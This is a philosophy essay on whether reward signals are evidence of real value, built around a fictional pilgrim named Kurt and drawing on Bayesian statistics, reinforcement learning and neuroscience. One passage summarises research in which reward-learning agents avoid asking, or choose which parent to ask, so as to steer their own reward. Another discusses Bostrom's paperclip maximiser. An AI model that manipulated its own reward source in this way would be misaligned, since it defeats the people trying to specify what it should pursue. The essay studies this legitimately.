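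Kurt succeeds at many things. He finds the shrine because his map is correct, and he starts his fast on time because he knows the date of Ash Wednesday. He may even predict correctly that a vigil will leave him elated. But in a world without holiness, accuracy about holiness can't explain any of these successes.

De Font-Reaulx can fairly reply that his theory is about motivation, not about whether people get what they are after. But this reply shows how little the argument from Kurt proves. Suppose a walker packs food for the three-kilometre walk to a hut. She would pack the same food if, unknown to her, the hut had burned down, so we can explain her packing without assuming that the hut exists. We could make the same argument about anything that people represent. Vision scientists still assume that objects really are at various distances, because one of their main aims is to explain how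 the visual system so often gets these distances right. If value representations are like representations of distance, as de Font-Reaulx says, it is natural to ask what they get right.

Most animals' representations of value seem to get something right. Thirsty monkeys go for juice, and rats learn to avoid food that has made them ill. Someone who explains this by saying that the animals represent value accurately has to say what the representations are accurate about. It may be something unlike goodness, such as the effects of food on survival, so this is not yet an argument for realism. Kurt's case can't help us decide, because de Font-Reaulx has imagined a world in which there may be nothing for Kurt's representations of holiness to get right.

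### From holiness to value in general

To answer the objector, de Font-Reaulx needs a conclusion about basic value, not only about holiness, so it matters what "Kurt optimises for holiness" means.

Saying that Kurt optimises for holiness might mean that he expects holy things to bring a great deal of basic value. This fits de Font-Reaulx's claim that every motivational state tracks the same quantity. But then holiness is just one of the things whose value Kurt estimates, as the doughnut was for the woman who read the label. If holiness turned out not to exist, that wouldn't show that basic value doesn't exist.

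Alternatively, holiness might be Kurt's basic value, the quantity that his value representations estimate. In that case a world without holiness contains none of Kurt's basic value, and he is the kind of example de Font-Reaulx needs. But then different agents can have different basic values, and "basic value", like "set point", names whatever has a certain role in a particular system. De Font-Reaulx can accept this, since his solution to the puzzle of reward requires only that the target stay the same within each agent. It does mean that we know what Kurt's basic value is only because de Font-Reaulx tells us, and we can't learn what ours is in the same way.

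Perhaps Kurt is only an illustration, and the argument would work for any quantity. We could then replace "holiness" with "goodness" in each premise and conclude that we can explain what people do without assuming that anything is good. Error theorists would welcome this version. A realist could object that value differs from holiness, because a mind couldn't represent value at all unless some things had it. Kurt's case doesn't rule this out. Even if nothing in his world is holy, pain may still be bad there and friendship good, and he may have formed his idea of holiness partly from his experience of such things. To answer the realist, we would have to ask whether people in a world without any value, which error theorists believe ours to be, could be motivated as we are.

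Kurt is also an unusual example if de Font-Reaulx is right to suggest that evolution steers us towards what is good for us. Most people's motivation would then be connected to something good in a way that Kurt's pursuit of holiness may not be. This doesn't rule Kurt out, but we couldn't assume that what is true of his target is true of everyone's.

Pursuing something that doesn't exist is also different from pursuing something that exists but isn't good. Kurt may be doing the first. Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known examples of the second in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he imagines artificial agents whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the decimal places of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

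Bostrom uses these agents to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but points out that he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a highly intelligent agent might lack the ability to understand them.

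The paperclip maximiser is in some ways a better example for de Font-Reaulx than Kurt is. Paperclips exist, so we can explain the machine's success as well as its efforts, without mentioning goodness. It makes many paperclips partly because it is right about where to find steel and how many paperclips it has already made. The number of paperclips is also independent of what anyone thinks, which shows that an optimisation target can be objective without being a value in the realist's sense. It would be a value in that sense only if the fact that there would be more paperclips counted in favour of making them, which is hard to believe.

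A realist might answer that the machine is accurate about paperclips but not about value. On de Font-Reaulx's externalism, a count of paperclips cannot motivate an agent by itself, just as an estimate of a melon's weight cannot. Something in the machine must also represent paperclips as worth making. The machine could then have the right count and still be wrong about value. But if its basic value is just the number of paperclips, there is no further estimate to get wrong. Bostrom's example works on either description, because he is interested in what such a machine would do.

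Someone who holds a burned hand under cold water differs from both Kurt and the machine. The pain she wants to reduce certainly exists, since she can hardly be mistaken about whether her hand hurts, and if anything is bad, pain is. A realist will naturally say that she goes to the tap because the pain is bad. An error theorist can say that she goes because it seems bad to her, which is compatible with Carruthers's view that unpleasant feelings represent badness. Both explanations predict that she goes to the tap, so her going there is no evidence that pain is bad, though the realist may have other good reasons for thinking so.

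We can also explain Kurt's walk to the shrine without deciding whether his figures of 8, 5 and 0 could be correct. If they are estimates of an amount of holiness and there is none, he is right about the cinema but overestimates the shrine and the vigil. Correcting his mistake would mean giving every option a 0. He would then lose all motivation, since motivation is proportional to expected basic value on de Font-Reaulx's account. But if the figures are more like hopes than estimates, he has no mistake to correct.

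## Learning about a value that may not exist

De Font-Reaulx calls reward signals evidence, and evidence is normally evidence of something. Wet pavement is evidence of rain because rain wets pavements. But if nothing is holy, holiness has never caused the awe that Kurt feels at a shrine, and it is unclear what his awe could be evidence of. If basic value does not exist, the same question arises about everyone's reward signals.

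Kurt can still have evidence of holiness in one sense. Le Verrier had evidence of Vulcan because such a planet would have explained Mercury's orbit. An observation supports a hypothesis in this sense if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on its rivals, even if the hypothesis is false. The probabilities P(o | s, a, s′, θ) in the formal model can work the same way. They are part of the agent's picture of the world, so Kurt can use them to draw conclusions from a feeling of awe even if nothing is holy.

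A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature in a stronger sense, since it rises and falls with the temperature. Awe can't rise and fall with holiness if holiness doesn't exist. De Font-Reaulx needs only the kind of evidence that Le Verrier had to explain why Kurt sets out for the shrine. But he also gives conditions under which an agent's estimates of basic value would become accurate, and they can become accurate only if the signals depend on basic value itself.

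### When estimates converge on the truth

To learn the true θ, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule mainly needs a well-specified model. One of its hypotheses about θ must be true, and the agent must be right about how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. If the signals also aren't systematically misleading, the agent's credence concentrates on the true θ and its estimates of long-run value approach the correct ones.

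Mice presumably don't compare hypotheses about θ, so de Font-Reaulx gives a separate condition for temporal-difference learning. The agent puts the signal o where the ordinary rule has the reward r. Its estimates then approach the correct values if, for the true θ,

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The signal for each step must be unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the basic value of that step. If a bathroom scale reads a kilo too high as often as it reads a kilo too low, the average of many readings will be close to the right weight. If it always reads a kilo too high, averaging more readings won't remove the error. The result relies on a 1992 proof by Peter Dayan and assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, which is unrealistic in a complicated world.

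De Font-Reaulx also describes a case in which learning fails. The agent's target is healthy eating, but its signal responds to sugar. Suppose an apple is really worth 1 and a soft drink −1, while the sugar in them produces signals of 0.3 and 0.9. After enough snacks, the agent will value the apple at 0.3 and the drink at 0.9. De Font-Reaulx says that there is "no convergence" here, but he must mean on the true values. The estimates do settle, because temporal-difference learning tends to make the value function approximate whatever reward the agent receives, as *Reward Function Design* points out. The agent's prediction errors then average zero, exactly as they would if its signal were a good guide to health.

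Nothing in this agent's learning distinguishes it from one that simply wants sugar. We know its target is health only because de Font-Reaulx stipulates it, as he does with Kurt and holiness.

It is also hard to say whether Kurt's own signals are unbiased. Suppose his signals at the shrine average 8. If the shrine's holiness is 0, they are 8 too high on average, and Kurt is in the same position as the agent that mistakes sugar for health. But perhaps "holiness" doesn't stand for any property. In that case no figure is correct, not even 0, and the right-hand side of the equation is undefined. His signals are neither biased nor unbiased, so the result doesn't apply to him.

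We could fill the blank with the average of the signals themselves. Every signal would then be unbiased by definition, but the sugar-eater could no longer be wrong about what is worth eating, and evidentialism would collapse into the constitutive view that de Font-Reaulx rejects. (A subtler proposal would appeal to the pattern of an agent's rewards as a whole, so that single signals could still mislead.)

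The comparison with perception is least helpful here. Someone who isn't sure how far away a hut is can walk there and count her steps. An agent never observes θ, so it can only check a reward signal against other signals and its own reasoning, which may all be wrong in the same direction. John Wentworth raises a similar difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, which asks how an AI could help a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. People usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what they will see and hear. A model that includes ghosts could do quite well on that test, but that wouldn't make its estimate of the ghosts' happiness correct.

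### A hundred pilgrimages

Suppose Kurt starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two views of holiness. On the relic view, holiness gathers around the remains of saints, so a pilgrimage brings 8 units of it and has a 0.8 probability of filling him with awe. On the charity view, holiness comes from helping people, so a pilgrimage brings only 1 unit and has a 0.3 probability of filling him with awe. He therefore expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units from a pilgrimage. In fact nothing is holy, and he feels awe on 60 per cent of his pilgrimages because of the music and the crowds.

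By Bayes' rule, each experience of awe multiplies the odds in favour of the relic view by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Each pilgrimage without awe multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The natural logarithms of these two factors are 0.981 and −1.253, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors. So the average change in the log-odds per pilgrimage is

0.6 × 0.981 − 0.4 × 1.253 ≈ 0.087

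After 100 pilgrimages, the expected log-odds are about 8.7, or odds of more than 6,000 to 1 in favor of the relic view. At those odds, Kurt expects 7.999 units of holiness from his next pilgrimage. Although he has updated correctly, he is practically certain of the relic view, which is false.

He could easily have ended up with the opposite conviction. The odds of 6,000 to 1 assume that he feels awe exactly 60 times. If he felt it only 50 times, the odds would be more than 800,000 to 1 for the charity view. He will favour the charity view if he feels awe 56 times or fewer, and the chance of that is almost one in four. After 1,000 pilgrimages, the chance that he favours the charity view is less than one in a hundred.

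Statisticians have studied this kind of learning for sixty years. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian's credence ends up concentrated on a set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true hypothesis. Otherwise, the set depends on which hypotheses the agent initially gave some credence and on how the observations are actually produced. It may then contain several hypotheses, and the agent's credences may never settle among them.

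Later work describes where the credence goes. According to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, it concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the data. This is a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts. To calculate it, we divide the real probability of each outcome by the probability that the hypothesis gives it, take the logarithm and average over the real outcomes. For the relic view this gives

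0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

and the same calculation for the charity view gives 0.192. The difference is the 0.087 by which the relic view gains on an average pilgrimage. It wins because it is the less bad of two bad predictors.

Kurt's credences might never settle if his two views predicted equally badly. Suppose that they gave awe probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that he felt it half the time. Each pilgrimage would then either multiply or divide the odds by 4, with equal probability, and Kurt would drift back and forth forever between near certainty of one view and near certainty of the other. But credences can also settle on a single hypothesis when the model is wrong, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk 1970) gives conditions under which they do. So if someone's values become stable with experience, that is not much evidence that the person has discovered anything.

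Kurt also chooses what evidence he gets. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents who act, observe the result and update a model that may be wrong, and notes that their actions sometimes never settle. For example, Kurt might visit shrines while he thinks holiness is mainly there, and pray at home while he thinks it is mainly in private prayer. If each practice produces less awe than he expects when he believes in it, he will keep losing faith in his current practice and returning to the other.

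Kurt might discover his mistake if he had given a credence of 1 per cent to a third view, that music and crowds produce awe with a probability of 0.6. After 100 pilgrimages with 60 experiences of awe, he would think this view about 700 times as likely as the relic view. But a believer might suggest that holiness works through the choir and produces awe 60 per cent of the time. The two views predict the same number of experiences of awe, so Kurt cannot learn which is right by counting them. Even if he felt awe in a concert hall too, he could conclude that concert halls are holy.

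De Font-Reaulx can correctly reply that none of this contradicts his results, since Kurt's model is not well specified. But his results apply only if basic value exists and the agent's signals are a good guide to it. They give us no reason to think that these conditions hold for us, and learning about holiness would feel much the same to Kurt whether or not they held for him.

### Scoring rules and priors

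Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives a reason to doubt that agents can learn what to optimise for. The talk is about praise and blame rather than evidentialism. Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if it has accurate expectations and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because it judges everything it learns by that same reward function. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does.

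An opponent might reply that learners often recover from a bad start, so perhaps agents with different reward functions would eventually agree. Bayesians with very different initial credences do so if they see enough evidence, provided that none of them started at 0 or 1. Sripada answers that this analogy wrongly treats reward functions like credences. Credences, which a Bayesian revises, correspond to value representations, while the reward function corresponds to a scoring rule, the standard that makes some credences more accurate than others.

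The Brier score, Sripada's example of such a rule, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives rain a probability of 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If she is 70 per cent confident, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she instead announced that rain was certain, she would expect a penalty of 0.3. The rule therefore encourages honest forecasts. It also lets her learn from the weather how likely rain is, but however much weather she observed, she could not learn from it that a different rule is the right measure of success.

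De Font-Reaulx can agree with most of this. He too thinks that an agent's optimisation target never changes. The agent learns the value of θ, and so how much basic value each option brings, and this learning changes its credences. Sripada even allows for something similar. In one of the talk's examples, a child innately likes the company of his father and friends and displays of athleticism. By watching the Detroit Lions with them, he becomes attached to the team, and its results then produce reward signals of their own. Sripada suggests that learning about a latent variable, which the learner can't observe directly, is a decent first account of how such attachments form.

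Sripada also considers agents whose target is as abstract as "do whatever morality requires". Such an agent could discover by reasoning that it ought not to deceive people, and change its behaviour. An agent whose target is "do whatever your selfish interests require" could follow the same reasoning without changing its behaviour. "Get as much basic value as possible" is at least as abstract, and it doesn't guide an agent until something determines what counts as evidence of basic value. In the formal model, the probabilities of signals given θ determine that.

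Suppose Kurt has an austere cousin who regards awe as a sign of vanity. She thinks awe has a probability of 0.3 if the relic view is true and 0.8 if the charity view is. After the same 100 pilgrimages, with awe on 60 of them, she is as sure of the charity view as Kurt is of the relic view. Both have updated perfectly, and more pilgrimages will only increase their disagreement. They could also try to learn how awe bears on holiness, but they would need further assumptions, just as Sripada says that an agent that learns its reward function needs a higher-order reward function it hasn't learned.

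If there are facts about holiness, at most one of the cousins interprets awe correctly. If there are none, their assumptions about awe have the same role as reward functions in Sripada's account. They determine what each cousin ends up pursuing, and no evidence can correct them. So the evidentialist's reply works well for a realist about basic value but much less well for anyone else.

A related problem arises in the mathematics of reward learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will choose between banking and medicine by asking one parent. Success as a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while success as a doctor brings only 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child learns something by asking. But if the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing the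 parent. A child who maximises reward will ask the mother even if doing so means losing a point, because 9 is more than 1, although losing the point gains nothing whichever career is right.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid with money in one direction and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent that could foresee this learned not to ask them. It remained formally undecided and went straight for the money, earning 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the doctor's standard. They conclude that learning about reward resembles ordinary Bayesian updating only if background facts about the environment determine the reward. They call such learning uninfluenceable.

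Uninfluenceable learning doesn't require basic value to be real, because Armstrong and colleagues define "uninfluenceable" relative to the agent's own beliefs about which environments are possible. Kurt meets the condition if he is convinced that God settled long ago where holiness is to be found. Suppose his credence in the relic view is 0.5 and he gives awe a probability of 0.55 on his next pilgrimage. Awe would raise his credence to 0.727, and its absence would lower it to 0.222. The weighted average is still 0.5, so he can't expect a pilgrimage to push him towards the answer he would like. He learns honestly because he believes in a fact that may not exist. If he stopped believing in it, he might start choosing shrines for their choirs in order to reach the answer he prefers.

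### Finding out

Suppose Kurt loses his faith to the point of thinking it 99 per cent likely that nothing is holy. His expectations for the walk, the vigil and the cinema shrink from 8, 5 and 0 units to 0.08, 0.05 and 0, so he still walks to the shrine. His motivation is a hundred times weaker, but he has no competing motivation. He would still walk if he thought the chance of holiness was one in a million. The options tie only when his credence in holiness is exactly 0, and Bayes' rule never takes a positive credence to 0 unless something happens that the hypothesis completely ruled out.

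Most people who stop believing in God don't keep living as believers on the remote chance that God exists, presumably because they care about other things too. The essay *ontological crisis in humans* treats loss of faith as a mild case, if it is a crisis at all, since a world of people and objects is much the same with or without gods. One commenter on the essay considers someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else. Once that concern disappears, preferences that had never made a difference decide what the person does. If Kurt optimises only for holiness, he has no such preferences to fall back on.

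An agent can also find that its values are undefined, which is different from finding that every option is worth 0. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that looks for loose change around the house. Its goals refer to coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one that contains only elementary particles, and the program crashes because its goals don't refer to particles. The essay expresses the worry that people may have no principled way out of such a crisis either.

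The optimistic response is to find something real that can play the role of the thing that turned out not to exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It would be more sensible for them to accept that the moving particles are the heat, and go on valuing it, than to despair because there is "really" no heat. According to the essay, logic doesn't force this choice. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent, but few undecided people would choose to value nothing.

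This works for heat because moving particles do everything people expected of heat, such as melting ice and flowing from hot things to cold ones. Music and crowds explain Kurt's awe, but they can't do the other things he expected of holiness, such as blessing people who don't know a relic is near. Arbital also considers more complicated cases, in which people treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as the same valuable thing. Kurt might similarly find that "holiness" covered both beauty and self-sacrifice, and he would then have to decide how much he cared about each.

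Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a mathematical procedure for making such decisions. It also introduced the term "ontological crisis", where an ontology is an agent's model of what there is. In de Blanc's models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. Each action leads from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state gives the agent certain observations. The agent's utility function measures how good each state is. When the agent adopts a new model, its utility function still applies only to the states of the old one.

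De Blanc translates each new state into one or more old states, with a probability for each. The agent then gives the new state the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. To find a good translation, a program also constructs one from old states to new ones. It adjusts both translations until each model's predictions about observations and the effects of actions, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

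De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and treated the new middle square as roughly half the old second square and half the old third. The agent therefore still wants to be at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand on the third square, the fourth square of the new corridor would have been worth 1 to it and the middle square about 0.5.

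The procedure assumes that the two models describe the same reality in similar ways, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. Colthurst (2013) objects that the translated utility function probably isn't the one the agent really wants. He also thinks that the evidence that changes an agent's model will usually suggest a translation too, as special relativity did by explaining how to combine velocities.

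Kurt's case supports the main objection. Real shrines inspire awe 60 per cent of the time. In his old model, a shrine rich in holiness would do so 80 per cent of the time and one with hardly any 30 per cent. If a translation had to match only the frequency of awe, it would treat a real shrine as a mixture of 60 per cent holiness-rich shrine and 40 per cent shrine with hardly any holiness, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The shrine would then be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 units to him, although he has just learned that it contains no holiness at all. A method that looks for the best counterpart of everything an agent believed in is not suited to cases where one of those things has no counterpart.

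Kurt's motivation might also survive unchanged. The choir still sings and he still feels awe, so his temporal-difference errors stay close to zero and that process doesn't lower the value of the shrine. Reflection could still lower it, as it did with the doughnut, but how far is a question for psychology. Many former believers still feel uneasy about breaking rules they no longer accept.

A 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describes the choice facing someone who has justified honesty, diligence and family loyalty by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn there are no ghosts, they could keep the values and drop the justification, or drop everything that depended on ghosts and live for beauty and physical pleasure. They could also try to work out which values they would have had anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.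 They might well distrust their first reaction, whatever it was.

Someone who sorts their values this way seems to be trying to get something right, and de Font-Reaulx can say they are still estimating basic value. On that account, the ghosts were never their basic value, and they only expected the ghosts to bring a great deal of it. This is the more natural way to understand most former believers, but it leaves open whether the quantity they are still estimating exists.

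### Acts that cannot be undone

Evidentialism also seems to give agents a reason to avoid irreversible acts. If reward signals are fallible evidence, something that now seems very valuable may later turn out not to be, and an agent that has kept its options open can then change course.

Suppose Kurt is thinking of giving his house to a shrine. He thinks this would gain him 10 units of holiness if the relic view is true, but lose him 6 if the charity view is true, because he could have used the house to shelter people. With even credences, he expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 units from giving it away now. If he could find out which view is true by waiting a year, he would give the house away only if the relic view turned out to be true. Even if the delay lost him 1 unit, he would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 units, so he should wait.

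An agent that simply wants reward signals can also have a reason to wait if it doesn't know which signals an act will bring. The evidentialist's reason applies in more cases, since even an agent that is certain of the signals could hesitate if it doubts that they are a good guide to value.

However, uncertainty doesn't always favour doing nothing. If the shrine will close this winter unless someone gives it a house, waiting is irreversible too. Uncertainty also doesn't help an agent that would rather stay uncertain, like the one that avoided asking its parents and went for the money. And Kurt's caution will last only as long as his doubts. After 100 pilgrimages, when his odds have reached 6,000 to 1, the chance to find out which view is true is worth about a thousandth of a unit to him. He will then give the house away at once, because of pilgrimages that gave him no evidence about holiness.

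## Whether brains carry value signals that represent anything

Kurt can be wrong about shrines only if the states that move him are estimates of something. If they aren't, they can't be accurate or inaccurate, and de Font-Reaulx wouldn't need real value to explain how they could be. Perhaps Kurt's brain contains no quantity that measures what his options are worth. Or perhaps it contains a value signal that works like an order, which he can obey or ignore but which can't be true or false.

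### A test for representation

In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones set a standard for claims that an emotion represents something, such as the claim that fear represents things as dangerous. The same standard suits value representations. A state that represents something must have a vehicle, an inner structure that carries the content. A robot that looked up its every move in a giant table might act as if it were afraid of dragons, but nothing inside it would stand for dragons. The state must also have accuracy conditions that don't depend on an interpreter. A red flag on a beach means danger only because people use it that way, whereas seeing a ball as round doesn't depend on any such convention.

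Schroeter and colleagues decide whether a state meets this standard by asking whether we would lose any explanation by leaving out what it supposedly represents. Some bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so cause the bacteria to swim down towards the oxygen-poor water they need to survive. We can explain this swimming completely without saying that the magnetosomes represent anything. The field turns the magnetosomes, the magnetosomes turn the bacterium, and its flagella push it the way it is facing. Scientists don't argue about whether the magnetosomes represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety, presumably because the answer wouldn't change the explanation.

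Vision is a better candidate for passing the test. When a friend walks away, her image on your retina shrinks, but she doesn't seem to shrink. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that the visual system uses the changing image to work out properties that stay the same, such as size and shape. To explain how it does this, we have to mention those properties and allow that the system can get them wrong. Burge thinks smell is different, because an animal can find food by moving to wherever the smell is stronger, without representing where the food is.

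Schroeter and colleagues argue that a response can suit a situation without representing it, so the fact that we call some wants mistaken doesn't show that wants have accuracy conditions. Salivating, for example, helps someone who is about to eat. It is useless to someone looking at a photograph of a cake, but it doesn't misrepresent the photograph.

The mouse that learned to value a sound is a better candidate for representing value than the bacterium, because temporal-difference learning is hard to describe without treating the sound's value as a forecast that can be too high or too low. But the mouse forecasts reward signals, whereas de Font-Reaulx needs a representation of what those signals are evidence of. To meet Burge's standard, the mouse would have to treat reward signals as the visual system treats the retinal image, and give the same signal more or less weight depending on how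 it came about.

De Font-Reaulx's model with a hidden parameter describes an agent that can correct its own reward signals. The woman in his example who put back the doughnut also does this, but she could read a label and knew what calories were. Schroeter and colleagues would want to know whether the part of her mind that assigns value could have made the correction without using her concepts. If only people with concepts can correct their reward signals, de Font-Reaulx's account of what mice represent faces a problem.

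### Evidence for a common scale

All this assumes that brains contain value representations. Many neuroscientists think they do, and that the brain compares different goods, such as apples and oranges, by valuing them on a single scale, which they call a common currency.

Much of the evidence comes from brain imaging. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) analysed 206 published studies of subjective value, which is what an option is worth to the person choosing, as measured by choices, bids or ratings. They looked for places in the brain where studies reported activity rising or falling with subjective value more often than would be expected by chance. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain, activity mostly rose with value. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, which uses these regions in its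 own analysis, notes that this held both for money and for primary rewards such as food. In other regions, including the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. These regions may respond to how much is at stake, whether the outcome is good or bad.

*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a study by Chib and colleagues that tested more directly, within a single experiment, whether different goods share a scale. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much people were willing to pay, whether for snacks, trinkets or money.

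A region might also respond to valuable things only because they attract attention. Punishments help to separate the two explanations, since a large loss is as striking as a large gain but has the opposite value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* made this comparison in 18 people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with value (p = 0.022) but not detectably with salience (p = 0.29), while the ventral striatum responded to both. This gives some support to the common scale, although such a small study could easily have missed a modest effect of salience.

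The brain regions whose activity follows value also do other things. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 imaging experiments and found that these regions overlap considerably with the default mode network, which is most active when people have no task to do. The overlap includes the central part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so activity there doesn't by itself show that someone is valuing anything.

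Sripada has built a general theory of agency, called valuationism, on the idea of a common scale. *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) sets out the theory, and *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026) defends it. Valuationism holds that people select actions by comparing value representations, which predict long-run reward. In a talk, Sripada applies this kind of model to buying things and moving the body, and also to directing attention, exerting self-control and deciding how long to deliberate.

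The 2026 paper responds to critics who argue that some routes to action bypass value and that very different psychological systems don't share a common currency. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* describes the second worry. If habit and planning each select an action by their own method, it isn't obvious why the brain would also need one central measure of value. A valuationist can answer that habit and planning often select different actions and that a shared scale would settle the conflict, but a simple rule that habit wins unless something unusual happens would also settle it.

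If valuationism is right, signals in the brain carry value representations, and these can be accurate or inaccurate in a sense, since a prediction of reward can be wrong. But Sripada takes the reward function as fixed in advance, so the predictions are only about reward and don't show whether reward tracks anything further. De Font-Reaulx can use Sripada's account of what carries value representations, but can't get from it the evidential connection between reward signals and basic value.

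### Choosing without values

Brains may not even carry a signal that could represent value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that people and animals usually choose without computing values. By "value" they mean a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. This corresponds to the reward r in reinforcement learning equations rather than the forecast V, although a forecast that adds up different rewards also needs them to be on one scale.

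They point out that choosing doesn't require such numbers. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and look at the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. Someone who chooses like this may consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of values could produce that pattern. A swarm of bees can choose a good home although no bee has worked out what any site is worth. A scout typically checks only three or four of the about twenty features that matter to bees, and not very well. She then advertises the site if it seems good enough, and scouts advertising different sites compete for followers.

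Many researchers have looked for neurons that encode value in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In a well-known 1999 experiment, neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like a preference than a value, since values are supposed to be what the brain compares to arrive at a preference.

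Hayden and Niv also discuss an experiment in which monkeys saw pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer program could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex more often than chance. But the neurons might have responded differently to four different outcomes, as they might to four different faces, without placing them on a scale. Hayden and Niv therefore propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode amounts of value, two pictures worth 0.05 millilitres each should together produce the same activity as one picture worth 0.10. They knew of no one who had tried this.

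Even a successful test would leave what they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Experimenters infer an animal's values from its choices, so anything in the brain that influences choice will correlate with value. To show that certain neurons encode value rather than preference, we would need cases where the two differ, and we have no independent way of measuring value to identify such cases.

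As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest that brains learn directly what to do. In the actor-critic method, one part of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. When things go better than expected, another part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses the third action, which is one of the two best, but its strengths don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

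Some human choices fit this picture. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the one that could only lose. Anyone who had learned the options' values would have done the opposite, but people who had learned to pick the better option in each pair and avoid the worse one might well choose as they did.

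Later studies don't clearly favour either side. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) still describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that encode the value of each option in the same way whatever the alternatives are. The brain may carry both value signals that depend on context and value signals that don't, which could help explain the disagreement. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains bid for snacks. Activity at some sites rose with the value of the snack on offer, while at others it also depended on the value of earlier snacks.

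*Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) addresses the suggestion that neurons encode which outcome is coming rather than what it is worth. As animals drank, they tired of some juices faster than of blackcurrant, and the rate at which they would trade one juice for another changed. The neurons' responses changed too, although the juices were the same. This doesn't solve the relativity problem, since the animals' preferences had also changed.

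According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, which suggests that the signals there contribute to those choices. But damaging the region or switching it off has had conflicting effects.

The brain may also work out values only when it needs them. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was a better match for the values people seemed to have reached while choosing than for the values they had reported beforehand. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* goes further and denies that there is any universal scale of value. On this view, people can compare options only with respect to some "covering value", which depends on their goals or current state.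 Someone might rank two flats by how well they suit a growing family, even if there is no further fact about which flat she values more.

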